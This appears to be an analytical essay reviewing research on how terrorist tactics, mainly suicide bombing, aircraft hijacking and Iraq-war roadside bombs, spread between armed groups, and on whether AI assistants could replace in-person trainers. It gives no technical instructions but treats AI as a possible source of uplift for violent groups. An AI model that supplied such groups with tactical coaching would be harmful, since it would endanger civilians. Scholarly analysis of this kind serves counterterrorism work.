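# Could AI assistants speed the spread of tactical innovations between armed groups?

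## How tactics pass from one armed group to another

Armed groups, meaning organisations outside the state that use violence for political ends, often borrow tactics from one another. They may be called insurgents, rebels or terrorists, depending on the war and the speaker. Suicide bombing, roadside bombs and armed drones each started with a handful of groups and later appeared in distant conflicts. These tactics usually spread slowly and unevenly. Some groups adopted them within a few years, others took decades, and many never managed to or never wanted to. AI assistants such as ChatGPT might change that pace, but whether they could depends on how groups borrow tactics.

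Faster spread can mean several things, which are worth measuring separately. The adoption lag is the time between a tactic's first use anywhere and its adoption by a given group. This lag gives defenders lead time, the interval between the first sign of a tactic and its arrival where they are. Borrowers may also alter a tactic to suit their own recruits, enemies and terrain. Uniformity is how alike different groups' tactics are after borrowing. A tactic could reach fifty groups in a year but look different in every one, so the lag would be much shorter while uniformity hardly changed.

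### Innovation, adoption and diffusion

A tactical innovation is a way of fighting that is new to the group using it, even if others have used it for years. Suicide bombing was an innovation for al Qaeda when it attacked two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, fifteen years after the Lebanese group Hezbollah used the tactic against the US Marine barracks in Beirut. An innovation need not involve new technology. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* describes military innovations as shifts in how organisations plan and conduct attacks, and counts suicide bombing among them because groups that adopt it have to train their people differently.

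Adopting a tactic means using it repeatedly, rather than trying it once and dropping it. The Tamil Tigers, separatist rebels in Sri Lanka, clearly adopted suicide bombing. They kept a specially trained unit, the Black Tigers, and chose their attackers from it.

Diffusion is the spread of an innovation from one group to others over time. *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns* (Knoll 2016) describes a process that runs from one actor to a network of adopters. Direct diffusion happens through contact, such as trainers, shared camps or defectors. For example, Hezbollah trained members of the Palestinian group Hamas after Israel expelled them to Lebanon in 1992. Indirect diffusion happens through watching, reading or imitation, without contact. Horowitz gives the example of Hamas taking inspiration from reports of the Tamil Tigers' suicide vest. Because Hamas learned one tactic through both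 channels, it would be misleading to sort groups too neatly into those with teachers and those without.

How a tactic is passed on matters because written instructions do not fully convey tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice or from a teacher. A bread recipe may say to knead until the dough feels smooth and springy, but a beginner won't know how springy that is. An experienced baker at the same table can settle it in a minute by pressing a thumb into the dough. Skillicorn, Walther and colleagues (2016) draw on research into social networks to make the same point in *Distance, Borders, and Time*, a study of political violence in North and West Africa. Better communication technology mostly helps people pass on what they can write down, while face-to-face contact remains crucial for the rest. Al Qaeda in the 1990s had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent people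 to learn from Hezbollah, a group whose theology it rejected.

An AI assistant falls somewhere between a written recipe and a baker who teaches in person. It is a general-purpose chatbot or agent built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text in reply; an agent can also carry out tasks on a computer. A manual gives every reader the same text, and a search engine finds pages about other people's kitchens, leaving the reader to work out which apply. The user of an assistant can describe a particular failure, such as a dense loaf made with wholemeal flour in a cold room, get an answer about that loaf, and ask again when the next one fails in a new way. This is some of what a teacher does, but the assistant cannot press the dough. It depends on what the user reports, and beginners often do not know which details matter. It can also sound as confident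 when it is wrong as when it is right. How much assistants could speed the spread of tactics depends largely on how much closer such a conversation comes to a teacher's help than a recipe does.

### The stages of a borrowed tactic

To adopt a tactic, a group has to hear of it, decide to try it, get the materials and people, learn to do it, and make it routine. The order can vary in practice, and a group can stall at any step.

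Armed groups usually hear about new tactics, because newspapers and television report spectacular attacks. In *How Terrorism Spreads*, an analysis of ethnic groups between 1970 and 2009, Polo calls exposure to other groups' violence necessary but not sufficient. Leaders must also decide that the example applies to them, and Polo argues that they look to groups they identify with, above all those that share their exclusion from political power. Even that may not be enough. The marginalised indigenous peoples of South America lived amid civil wars and very high levels of terrorism, mostly leftist, yet no organisation claiming to represent them adopted it. Non-violent tactics spread among them instead.

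Getting the materials and people for a tactic can be hard even when the tactic costs little. Suicide bombing is cheap, but according to Horowitz every existing group that used it had to change how it recruited. The Colombian rebels of the FARC reportedly tried to adopt it and failed. Adoption capacity, the money and organisational flexibility a group needs to take up an innovation, differs from one innovation to the next.

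Tacit knowledge counts most at the learning stage, which is also where a trainer saves the most time. Making the tactic routine is different work, because someone has to keep finding recruits, supplies and instructors after the first attempt. In an established group, that person competes with colleagues who built their standing on older methods. Horowitz notes that armed groups develop hierarchies much as firms do, with members and subunits gaining or losing prestige as their ideas succeed or fail. The adoption lag spans all of these stages, so speeding up one achieves little for a group that is stuck at another.

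### Copying or coincidence

Suppose two groups in neighbouring countries start using much the same roadside bomb within a year of each other. One may have copied the other, they may have invented it independently, or both may have responded to the same change, such as an army starting to patrol by road. Social scientists call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s about customs that anthropologists had found in many societies. In *Galton's problem and contagion in international terrorism along civilizational lines*, Neumayer and Plümper (2010) point out that one attack may follow another because the same underlying cause triggered both. After allowing for shared shocks, trends and regional clustering, they still found a small contagion effect in international terrorism after the Cold War.

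Aircraft hijacking gave researchers an early chance to test these explanations against each other, because US aviation officials recorded each attempt and its outcome. Until the mid-1960s there were never more than ten attempts worldwide in a year. In 1969 there were 39 on flights from US airports alone. Robert Holden's 1986 study of the American wave, which Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) describe in detail in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, defined contagion as a rise in the rate of new attempts after an earlier one. Holden then looked for signs of imitation. Publicised attempts should prompt more new attempts than unpublicised ones, successes more than failures, and hijackings of US carriers more than those of foreign ones. Hijackers should also inspire others with the same aim, whether that was transport, often to Cuba, or ransom.

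Each successful transport hijacking in the United States led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful extortion hijacking led to an average of two, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed attempts had no detectable effect, and neither kind of hijacking led to the other. This pattern is evidence of copying, because lax airport security would have encouraged both kinds of hijacker, and as much after failures as after successes.

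Dugan and colleagues re-examined the question using 826 hijacking attempts worldwide, up to 1985. They found that new attempts came sooner after a run of successes close together, and concluded that recent attempts did not in themselves prompt new ones. The second conclusion deserves less weight, because the coefficient in their table is negative for each extra day since the last attempt, which seems to fit the opposite reading. Opportunity clearly mattered as well. US airports got metal detectors and police at the checkpoints in early 1973, and there were two hijackings of flights from the United States that year.

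Among the 123 hijackings that Dugan and colleagues classed as terrorist, runs of successes made no difference to the likelihood of further hijackings. The sample is small, and the study used the aviation authority's definition of success, which required the hijackers to reach their destination and escape immediate death or arrest. The attacks of 11 September 2001 failed by that definition. A group that wanted publicity may have learned from hijackings recorded as failures.

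Work on terrorism itself began with counts of attacks by country. In 1980 Manus Midlarsky, Martha Crenshaw and Fumihiko Yoshida examined international terrorism from 1968 to 1974 using two probability distributions. If attacks happen independently and at the same rate everywhere, the number per country follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Contagion makes the counts vary more between countries, so the negative binomial distribution, which has a larger variance, fits better. It also fits better when nobody copies anybody and some countries are simply more violent than others, which is Galton's problem again. Midlarsky, Crenshaw and Yoshida concluded that attacks in Latin America and Western Europe had "demonstration effects" on other countries. *The Contagious Diffusion of Worldwide Terrorism* (LaFree, Xie and Matanock, 2018) repeats Edward Heyman and Edward Mickolus's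 objection that the figures showed European rates rising after Latin American ones, but not whether any groups in the two regions had dealings with each other.

LaFree and colleagues looked at 115,228 attacks in 148 countries between 1970 and 2013. They counted a case of contagious spread whenever a country went from few attacks to many within a year while bordering a country that already had many. This happened in 69 of 6,216 possible cases, or 1.1 per cent. Jumps in countries without such a neighbour were about 50 per cent more common, but still rare. The researchers expected the internet to make these jumps steadily more important relative to spread across borders, but found no consistent sign of this.

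This is good evidence against the picture of terrorism as an epidemic, but much weaker evidence about tactics. A group can completely change how it fights while the number of attacks stays flat, and a country that is already violent cannot count as a new case however many ideas its groups pick up. Some of the 69 cases may also involve only one group. In the clearest recent case, the spread from Somalia to Kenya in 2011, al-Shabaab often carried out the attacks on both sides of the border.

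Other researchers use the timing of individual attacks. White, Ruggeri and Porter (2016), in *Modelling the Proliferation of Terrorism Via Diffusion and Contagion*, use "diffusion" for something else, a response to outside events without any imitation, and "contagion" for the influence of past attacks on later ones. Their expected number of attacks on day t is, in simplified notation,

λ(t) = b(t) + Σ δ(s) · Y(s) · g(t − s), summed over all earlier days s.

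Here b(t) is the background rate that outside events drive, Y(s) is the number of attacks on day s, δ(s) is the average number of further attacks each of those sets off, and g spreads that effect over the following days. For Afghanistan from 2000 to 2016, δ stayed below one, and follow-on attacks came an average of 1.6 days later. That is too soon for anyone to have learned a new tactic, so the model captures the tempo of a campaign. Copying over months would probably end up in the background term, because b(t) is a flexible curve fitted to the same data.

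A group that attacks soon after another is not necessarily imitating it, either. Chuang, Ben-Asher and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Local alliances and rivalries shape near-repeat terror activity*, compared the time between attacks within 20 kilometres of each other with the gaps expected by chance. Local insurgents struck back quickly after attacks by a global rival, al-Qaeda or the Islamic State, while the global groups held off after attacks by insurgents. Allied groups stepped up their attacks together. Retaliation and coordination both produce clusters of attacks that look like contagion.

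Polo's study comes closer to showing that identifiable groups copy each other. An ethnic group that faced discrimination was about five times as likely to use terrorism if at least one politically excluded group nearby had done so the year before. The result held when only groups across a border counted, which rules out competition for the same supporters as the explanation, and when the study controlled for civil war next door and for worldwide shocks in a given year. Violence by nearby leftist or purely religious groups had no such effect, and neither did violence by similarly excluded groups when the analysis ignored distance. That last result is evidence against the idea that news coverage alone spreads terrorism. However, the study uses nearness as a proxy for contact, which nobody observed, and it measures only whether a group carried out any terrorist attack that year, whatever the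 method.

To learn how a particular tactic spread, researchers have to trace it from group to group and establish which groups had dealings with each other before each adoption. Knoll did this for suicide bombing and for seven kinds of improvised explosive device (IED), the home-made bombs of the Iraq War. Horowitz statistically compared the groups that took up suicide bombing with the many that did not.

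## Suicide bombing and the limits set by ties and organisation

Suicide bombing is a good tactic to trace because its modern history has a fairly clear beginning and an attack leaves little doubt about the method. Horowitz counts only attacks in which the attacker's death is itself the means of killing, so he excludes raids in which the attackers merely expect to die. Japanese pilots attacked ships this way in 1944 and 1945, but the method was then almost unused until a bombing in Lebanon in 1981. Hezbollah, which Shia militants formed in 1982 with help from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, carried out its first suicide attack that November, on an Israeli military post in Tyre. Less than a year later it killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. After that, any armed group that followed the news knew about the tactic.

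### From Lebanon to Sri Lanka, Gaza and East Africa

The Tamil Tigers adopted suicide bombing in 1987. In a 2008 lecture published by FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, Horowitz says they used it mostly for assassinations and against guarded targets, in place of military operations beyond their means. By 2003 they had carried out 191 suicide attacks, compared with 224 by all Middle Eastern groups. Some Tigers had trained abroad alongside Middle Eastern and North African groups around 1980, but mostly before Hezbollah's first suicide attack, so they probably learned of the tactic from afar. Hamas later imitated the Tigers' suicide vest, also from afar.

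The link from Hezbollah to Hamas is the usual example of direct diffusion, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. On 17 December 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Marj al-Zuhur in Lebanon. Al-Monitor (2013) dates the first direct contact between the two movements to that deportation. The Algemeiner's *Hezbollah's Pioneering Role in Suicide Terrorism* cites the analyst Ely Karmon, who says that Hezbollah trained the deportees in suicide bombing and that they organised the first attacks after returning home a year later.

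Somebody in Hamas had the idea of suicide bombing, and the means to act on it, before most of the deportees came home from Lebanon. Hamas's first suicide car bombing was on 16 April 1993, and JTA's *As the Deportees Prepare to Return, Palestinian Moderates Voice Concern* (1993) describes nearly 400 of the men still encamped in Lebanon that August. According to The Independent's *What the Palestinian exiles learnt at their mountain university*, only a handful spent several nights with Hezbollah fighters, and the story that the deportees had learned sabotage was an Israeli claim that Hamas eagerly endorsed. Horowitz also warns that first-hand evidence is lacking. Hezbollah may well have shaped the later campaign, since Al-Monitor describes twenty years of military training and help with arms. According to *The deportation of Marj al-Zuhur*, the exile may also have given Hamas an occasion to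 modernise its political and armed structures.

The evidence is better for al Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2001 attacks, reports that talks in Sudan in late 1991 or 1992 led to an informal agreement between al Qaeda and Iranian operatives to cooperate on training. Senior al Qaeda members went to Iran soon afterwards. Another delegation went to Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in the autumn of 1993 and was trained there by Hezbollah, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. Bin Laden was reportedly most interested in the 1983 barracks bombing. Religious differences between Sunni and Shia militants evidently did not prevent this cooperation. Yet good training did not remove other causes of delay. The embassy bombings in East Africa came in August 1998, almost five years after the Bekaa trip. The Commission attributes much of the wait to the loss of al Qaeda's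 base in Sudan, which also came with serious money problems.

Horowitz's map of these relationships has two hubs, Hezbollah in the 1980s and al Qaeda from the mid-1990s. Nearly every group that adopted the tactic before mid-2006 had a direct or indirect link to an earlier adopter. Knoll also counted such links. Indirect links are weak evidence, though, because they may only mean that a group had read about another group's attacks, and many groups that never used the tactic read the same news.

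### Adoption capacity theory

Most groups did not adopt suicide bombing, even though the idea was widely available. Horowitz explains this with adoption capacity theory, which distinguishes an innovation's financial intensity, the money and material an organisation has to mobilise, from the organisational capital it requires, which is the ability to change doctrine, training and habits. By a commonly cited estimate, a suicide attack costs only about $150, but it requires a great deal of organisational capital. A group has to find people willing to die, replace them, and justify their deaths to the remaining members. Much of its existing training, which traditionally taught people to evade capture and withstand interrogation, is no use for suicide attacks.

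The theory comes from research on companies. Clayton Christensen's work on disk-drive makers and Rebecca Henderson's on makers of chip-manufacturing equipment found that established firms are good at improving what they already do and often bad at switching to something that needs new routines. The switch devalues old expertise, and the people who have that expertise tend to be in charge. Horowitz expects much the same of armed groups. He uses a group's age as a rough measure of its internal rigidity, which nobody can observe directly.

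The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland after 1969, is Horowitz's clearest example. It modelled itself on an army, with brigades and battalions, and was very good at refining the methods it already had. Its own documents listed the safety of its volunteers among the criteria for a successful operation, which is hard to reconcile with a tactic that requires a volunteer to die. It forced some drivers to carry bombs by threatening their families, but Horowitz does not count these as suicide attacks because the drivers were not members and had not chosen to die. ETA, the Basque separatist group, never adopted the tactic either.

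Fatah, the dominant faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), adopted suicide bombing only in the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, when it created the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades. This was almost two decades after the first attacks in Lebanon and at least seven years after Hamas, which had the same enemy, began using the tactic. Fatah's members had earned their standing through hijackings, kidnappings and remotely detonated bombs.

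Each of these cases has another explanation. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca argue that the Provisional IRA feared losing the support of the people who sheltered it if suicide bombings killed civilians. Fatah spent most of the 1990s negotiating with Israel and running the new Palestinian Authority, and may have had less use for the tactic. Horowitz replies that Hezbollah and Hamas both had political wings and used suicide bombing anyway. That weakens the idea that politics always restrains a group, but it doesn't settle whether Fatah wanted to use the tactic in 1995.

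### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

Much earlier work had studied only the groups that used suicide bombing. Its best-known argument is Robert Pape's, quoted in Good Authority's *Reassessing the Reassessment of the Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, that suicide terrorism is mainly a product of foreign military occupation or the belief that one's land is occupied. But even if most groups that use the tactic feel occupied, that alone doesn't show that occupation sets them apart, because most groups that don't use it might feel occupied too.

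Horowitz therefore began with 823 groups from a database covering 1968 to mid-2006, compiled by the research organisation RAND and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. Some were little more than a name. He dropped every group that had carried out only one attack or had killed no one. That left 233 groups, of which 41 had used suicide attacks and 192 had not.

He compared them with a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a group changes the odds of adoption. In simplified form,

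log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·age + c·religious + d·(age × religious) + other terms.

Here p is the probability that a group used the tactic, and "religious" is 1 for groups fighting for explicitly religious reasons and 0 for the rest. The d term lets the effect of age differ between the two kinds of group. The estimates were −0.01 for b and −0.095 for d, so each extra year cut the odds of adoption by about 10 per cent for a religious group but only about 1 per cent for a non-religious one. Religious groups had a 50 to 60 per cent probability of adoption in their first five years, 27 per cent at 15 years and 15 per cent at 22. Even the youngest non-religious groups had a probability of around 8 per cent.

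A strong link to al Qaeda multiplied a group's odds of adopting suicide bombing roughly sixfold, with other factors held constant. This is the most direct statistical sign that ties mattered. Horowitz also reads the religious result as evidence that a shared faith gave groups in different countries a channel for passing on skills. These data are not enough to separate that explanation from one specific to Islam, since 69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic and none of the other six adopted the tactic.

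Horowitz tests Pape's argument using groups with nationalist or separatist aims, which were not significantly more likely to adopt suicide bombing. The Provisional IRA and ETA show that a sense of occupation is not enough for a group to adopt it. It is harder to say whether a sense of occupation makes adoption more likely. The estimated effect of nationalist or separatist aims was positive, with a margin of error wide enough to allow a fairly large effect, and separatist groups are not always occupied.

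### The dispute over age and motive

In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli (2014) argue that Horowitz's results no longer support the theory once the problems in his design are corrected. Their most damaging point is that he calculated a group's age by subtracting the year it formed from 2006, even if the group no longer existed by then. A group that formed in 1983 and fell apart within a year therefore counts as 23 years old, while one that formed and fell apart in 2005 counts as one year old. So the variable measures when a group formed. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when suicide bombing was famous worldwide and some new groups may have formed intending to use it.

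The 50 to 60 per cent figure above for young religious groups therefore describes groups that formed in the few years before 2006. Hezbollah used the tactic in its first year but is counted as a 24-year-old organisation. Hamas was about five when it began using it and is counted as 18.

Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz assumed every group under threat would be interested in the tactic, and so treated any group without it as unable to adopt it. They suggest that groups want suicide attacks when the enemy's army is too strong for ordinary attacks. To measure this, they used the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group faced. Groups fighting more heavily armoured states were more likely to adopt the tactic. With this measure in the analysis, Horowitz's age variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models.

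The study also tested group size, because the business research behind the theory attributes slow adoption to an organisation's size at least as much as to its age. It sorted groups into four bands, from under a hundred members to over ten thousand. Bigger groups were no less likely to adopt suicide bombing, and in some versions of the analysis they were more likely to.

Horowitz replied in January 2015 that the theory's core prediction about age had always concerned timing: groups that formed before 1981 had built their routines before the tactic appeared, so they should find it harder to absorb. He added tests that dropped groups that had ended before 1987 and that controlled for each group's last year of activity. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli welcomed the tests but replied that they still could not separate flexible groups from eager ones. A group active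 from 1977 to 1987 would have seen few suicide attacks, while one active from 1987 to 1997 would have lived through the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas. Later groups might adopt the tactic more often simply because they had seen more suicide attacks.

Horowitz also doubted the armour measure, because suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, and because the figures stop in 2001. Gilli and Gilli answered that a state which protects its patrols probably protects its buildings too. By their count, 64.5 per cent of suicide attacks were on security targets and 12.2 per cent on political ones, and both are usually well guarded. They had left out later figures because several countries raised military spending in response to suicide attacks. Horowitz also called the four size bands too coarse, but his own reanalysis likewise found that size had either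 no effect or a positive one.

Neither side has a full explanation. The age figures are poor evidence that older groups are more rigid. The armour measure describes the enemy state, so every group fighting that state gets the same score. It therefore cannot explain why Hamas began suicide bombing years before Fatah. That difference must come from something about the two organisations or their politics.

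The evidence for ties holds up better. Gilli and Gilli credit Horowitz with testing the effect of contact with groups that had mastered the tactic, and they do not dispute that result. But it has a weakness, because a group that had already decided on suicide bombing might seek out al Qaeda for help. Horowitz replies that seeking help shows there was something to learn. This is a fair reply about skill, but it leaves open whether contact ever made a group want to adopt the tactic.

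Gilli and Gilli do not deny that organisation matters in general, and they have argued elsewhere that it slows the spread of drone warfare. Both sides studied the same groups, with data up to 2006. Jeffrey William Lewis, a historian of the tactic, notes that suicide attacks fell between 2007 and 2011 and then rose to a record in 2015, so much of the tactic's history falls outside their data.

### Whose example counts, and what supporters will accept

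A group's wish to adopt a tactic, which neither side could measure well, depends partly on whom it regards as its own kind. The best evidence is Polo's research on ethnic groups, which found that excluded groups imitate excluded neighbours. Groups responded more strongly the more thoroughly the state shut them out of power, and they did not respond to violence by neighbours with a share in government. Polo estimates that from 2000 to 2009, discrimination against a group raised its own probability of using terrorism by about 12 percentage points. As neighbouring groups reacted to one another, the same discrimination added about 13 points in total among the groups connected to it.

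Polo also tested whether denser media made this imitation stronger, and found no sign that it did. Censorship may partly explain the result, since governments often restrict internet access for the groups they exclude. A national index of media density is also a rough measure of what a group's leaders know. The study applies to suicide bombing only by analogy, and the Tamil Tigers clearly did not need to be near Lebanon to adopt the tactic, since they were thousands of kilometres away.

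Supporters also influence whether a group adopts suicide bombing. Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, argue that the tactic spreads more easily in collectivist societies, which put the group's interests ahead of the individual's. They suggest that organisations in these societies find volunteers more easily and face less outrage when those volunteers die. Using event history analysis, which tracks whether and when each group adopts the tactic, they found a strong correlation between collectivism and adoption. This method suits the question better than a single snapshot taken in 2006.

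*Culture and Terrorism (2015)* adds some support of a different kind. It found that suicide bombing was related to the standard scales that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede devised for comparing national cultures, but found no such relationship for terrorism as a whole. If the scales only distinguished violent places from peaceful ones, they should have been related to both.

In *One-for-all cultures foster suicide bomber terrorism*, a Cornell University account of the work (Friedlander, 2013), Genkin asks why no organisation based in Europe or North America had adopted suicide bombing, given that it was so effective and that about a quarter of terrorist groups were using it by 2006. The contrast is real but not clear-cut, since Chechen rebels used the tactic inside Russia, and the four men who bombed London's transport network in July 2005 had grown up in Britain. A national average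 is a poor guide to a small circle of militants with its own loyalties.

Culture also changes too slowly to explain much about why some groups adopted suicide bombing years before others. Lebanon was presumably no less collectivist in 1975 than in 1982, and Fatah and Hamas drew on the same Palestinian society. Culture may still help explain which groups could have used the tactic without losing their supporters.

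### Knowing about a tactic and taking it up

Horowitz thinks that many of the 192 groups that never adopted suicide bombing could not adopt it, and Gilli and Gilli think that many did not want to. Who is right matters less for an AI assistant, because neither explanation is that the groups had not heard of the tactic. An assistant could have told ETA's leaders whatever was in print about Hezbollah's campaign, but it could not have changed who held rank in ETA or what Basque supporters would forgive. A group with no interest in a tactic is also unlikely to ask an assistant about it.

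Advice could still matter to a group that has already decided to attack. Al Qaeda had, and it sent people abroad to learn what it did not know how to do. If an assistant could replace part of such a trip, the groups with most to gain would be those with the motive and the organisation but no experienced allies. Suicide bombing is a poor case for judging how large that gain might be, because for most groups the hard part was organisational. Good advice could make more difference with tactics that depend more on technical skill and have to change whenever the enemy finds a way to counter them.

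## Roadside bombs in Iraq and what the internet changed

The insurgency in Iraq from 2003 to 2011 is the closest historical test of whether a new information technology changes how tactics spread. Insurgents relied heavily on IEDs, and by then anyone could publish instructions or footage online. The Week's *IEDs* reported that any advance in the bombs quickly spread over the internet. If so, contact between groups should have mattered much less in Iraq than it did for al Qaeda in the 1990s.

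Analysts disagreed about how far the internet had changed armed groups. Marc Sageman claimed in *Leaderless Jihad* that it had transformed the way terrorists dealt with one another. In *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, Tucker (2010) compared that claim with the available research and doubted it. In *Network Technologies for Networked Terrorists*, Don, Frelinger and colleagues (2007) expected new communication tools to make groups modestly more efficient, mainly in support work, without dramatically improving their attacks. These arguments were about armed groups in general, while Knoll's dissertation followed particular tactics.

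### Twelve adoptions and seven devices

Knoll asked whether innovations now pass between groups that share no social network. Earlier research had found that they rarely do, and Knoll notes that this pattern had held for a century even as information travelled ever faster. To see whether the internet had changed this, he traced the spread of one innovation from before the internet era and a set of innovations from within it, then compared their routes.

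Between 1981 and 2000, suicide bombing passed between groups that shared a social network in 11 of 12 instances, so armed groups fitted the established pattern. To study the internet era, Knoll traced seven kinds of IED through the Iraq War, treating each as a separate innovation. The less complex devices spread across both social and geographic boundaries, while the more complex ones stayed within social networks, much as suicide bombing had.

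The difference between simple and complex tactics therefore matters more here than the difference between bombs and other weapons. A group can learn a simple tactic from a description and a few attempts. With a complex tactic, a beginner who follows the description will probably keep failing until someone skilled points out the mistake. Suicide bombing doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its difficulty was mostly organisational, so groups may have needed each other's help with recruitment as much as with technique.

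### How much weight the result can bear

The 12 instances are closer to a complete list of such transfers than a random sample, so the larger uncertainty is how to classify each one. One researcher might reasonably count the Tamil Tigers' early training alongside Middle Eastern groups as a shared network, and another might not. If the instances were a random sample, their small number would mean that the true share passing through a social network could plausibly lie anywhere between about 62 per cent and nearly 100 per cent.

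It would also help to know how many groups that never adopted suicide bombing shared a network with a group that had. If most militant groups of the period were loosely connected anyway, 11 out of 12 would be unremarkable. Horowitz's study, which included non-adopters, offers some reassurance because it found that groups with strong links to al Qaeda had much higher odds of adopting the tactic.

If three of the seven devices stayed within networks and complexity had no effect on spread, the chance that those three were exactly the three most complex would be 1 in 35. If only two stayed within networks, the chance would be 1 in 21. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the split, provided that the seven cases are independent and that whoever judged the devices' complexity did so without regard to how they had spread. Neither condition can be safely assumed. All seven devices come from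 the same war, and often perhaps from the same people.

Complexity is also partly a matter of opinion. The Week mentions reports linking Iran to a powerful device that first appeared in Iraq in 2005. RANE's *Afghanistan Another Round in the IED Game* (2010) describes the same device as not particularly complex under the right conditions. How complex a device is may depend on whether a group has good materials and a workshop.

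Tracing who learned from whom is harder still. According to OODA Loop's *The Evolution of Improvised Explosive Devices*, US intelligence estimated that about 100 IED cells were operating in Iraq, usually with no more than five to ten members. Many worked on contract for several insurgent groups. Two groups that had no dealings with each other could therefore start using the same device in the same month because they had hired the same specialists. To an outsider, it would wrongly seem that one group had learned from the other, perhaps over the internet.

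Ties between individuals are easy to miss even among well-studied groups. According to the Washington Institute, al Qaeda and Hezbollah have no known links between their headquarters but keep up occasional personal ties in training and logistics. Missed ties would exaggerate how often simple devices spread between unconnected groups. They may affect the finding on complex devices less, because an army that encounters an advanced bomb has good reason to look for a foreign sponsor, and nobody investigates crude bombs as thoroughly.

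That sponsor could also be why the complex devices did not spread. The Week reports that the US military was convinced that bombs Hezbollah had developed for use against Israeli soldiers had reached Iraq from Lebanon. If Iran and Hezbollah supplied equipment only to their allies, then which groups had a complex device would show whom they chose to arm, but little about whether outsiders could have learned to make one.

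For simple devices, the problem is Galton's again. The simpler a device is, the more likely two groups are to come up with it separately, so some of the jumps may have been coincidences.

The most serious gap is that Knoll's comparison between eras includes no simple tactic from before the internet. It includes a demanding tactic from that period, and both simple and complex devices from the internet era. Aircraft hijacking partly fills the gap. It spread quickly among people who mostly had no connection with each other, so newspapers and television were evidently enough to spread it. The parallel is loose, because hijackers were often individuals rather than groups.

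Older examples include dynamite and a later mass-produced weapon. A War on the Rocks review of *Power to the People*, Audrey Kurth Cronin's history of how armed groups took up new weapons, says both spread widely because they were cheap and very useful. People could buy or steal them, and most of the skill had gone into making them. These examples suggest that simple means of violence never depended much on personal ties to spread.

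So Knoll's conclusion that the pattern changed in the internet era is less certain than his finding that simple and complex devices spread differently. The internet may only have spread simple tactics further by a route that already existed. It may also have led groups to adopt them sooner, but evidence about who learned from whom cannot show whether it did.

### What a manual leaves out

There is a good theoretical reason to expect a difference between simple and complex devices. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Michael Kenney, who studies how armed groups learn, challenged the common view that militants could train online and do without camps or experience. He uses the Greek word techne for technical knowledge that can be written down in small explicit steps and is the same everywhere. He uses another, mētis, for practical knowledge that people get by doing something and that varies from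 place to place. Militants can share a great deal of techne over the internet, along with religious and ideological material, but it is not much use for passing on mētis.

Mētis is close to tacit knowledge but broader, because it includes knowing one's way around a particular city as well as having a feel for a craft. Someone can have one kind of knowledge without the other, and Kenney's cases include both kinds.

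The cases in Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) come from five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain. He interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials, and he read court documents. In one comparison, the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were highly educated but less skilled than the petty criminals who had killed 56 people in London in 2005, so general education is a poor substitute for experience. But two of the 2005 bombers had also trained in Pakistan. Kenney thinks this merely added to what they knew from growing up in Britain, though their time in Pakistan could as easily be a sign that the training mattered.

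Other cases are about local knowledge. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al Qaeda originally meant them to be pilots in the attacks of 11 September 2001. They struggled even to rent a flat in California. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years. In Madrid in 2004, several of the train bombers drew on contacts and experience from drug trafficking. These examples are persuasive evidence that operating in an unfamiliar country is difficult. They are weaker evidence on whether a written manual can replace a trainer in teaching technique, because a foreign trainer could not have supplied the local knowledge either.

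Kenney also treats al Qaeda's having made little use of the internet for training as evidence of the internet's limits. Its limited value is one likely reason al Qaeda used it so little. Another is fear of surveillance, since Kenney himself reports that the security services were intercepting militants' communications.

Knoll's complex devices fit Kenney's argument well. The simple ones are harder to reconcile with its strongest form, which holds that operational skill does not spread online. Either they required so little skill that techne was enough, or the people who used them got the necessary practice elsewhere.

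RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) shows that a manual supplies only part of what a group has to learn. It divides a group's learning into acquiring information, interpreting it, distributing it to members and storing it so that it survives the loss of some of them. The internet mostly helps with acquiring and distributing. Groups also learn from their own experience, which insurgents in Iraq could get from the war. A group fighting every week gets much more of it than a small cell in Europe. Kenney points out that practice exposes such a cell to police and suspicious neighbours, so some militants cut it short and finish their training without the skill they wanted.

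A device that spread easily among Iraqi insurgents might therefore not be simple for everyone. The same file could be enough for a group in a war zone and almost useless to four people in a rented house. The figures for 2011 are compatible with this. CTID, a US Army threat-analysis office, noted a drastic rise in IED attacks outside Iraq and Afghanistan in the first nine months of that year and said that criminals as well as terrorists had taken up the tactic. Yet the vast majority of civilian casualties from IEDs in 2011 were in three countries with active insurgencies, Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan (Small Arms Survey, 2013). Casualty counts also depend on how often groups attack and whom they target, so they are only a rough guide to skill.

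### Exchanges that needed people on the spot

Cases where outsiders came to live and work with another group show more clearly what a teacher adds. RAND's *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth*, by Kim Cragin, Peter Chalk, Sara Daly and Brian Jackson, examined 11 groups in Mindanao in the southern Philippines, in the West Bank and Gaza, and in south-west Colombia. RAND (2007) described two exchanges when it announced the study.

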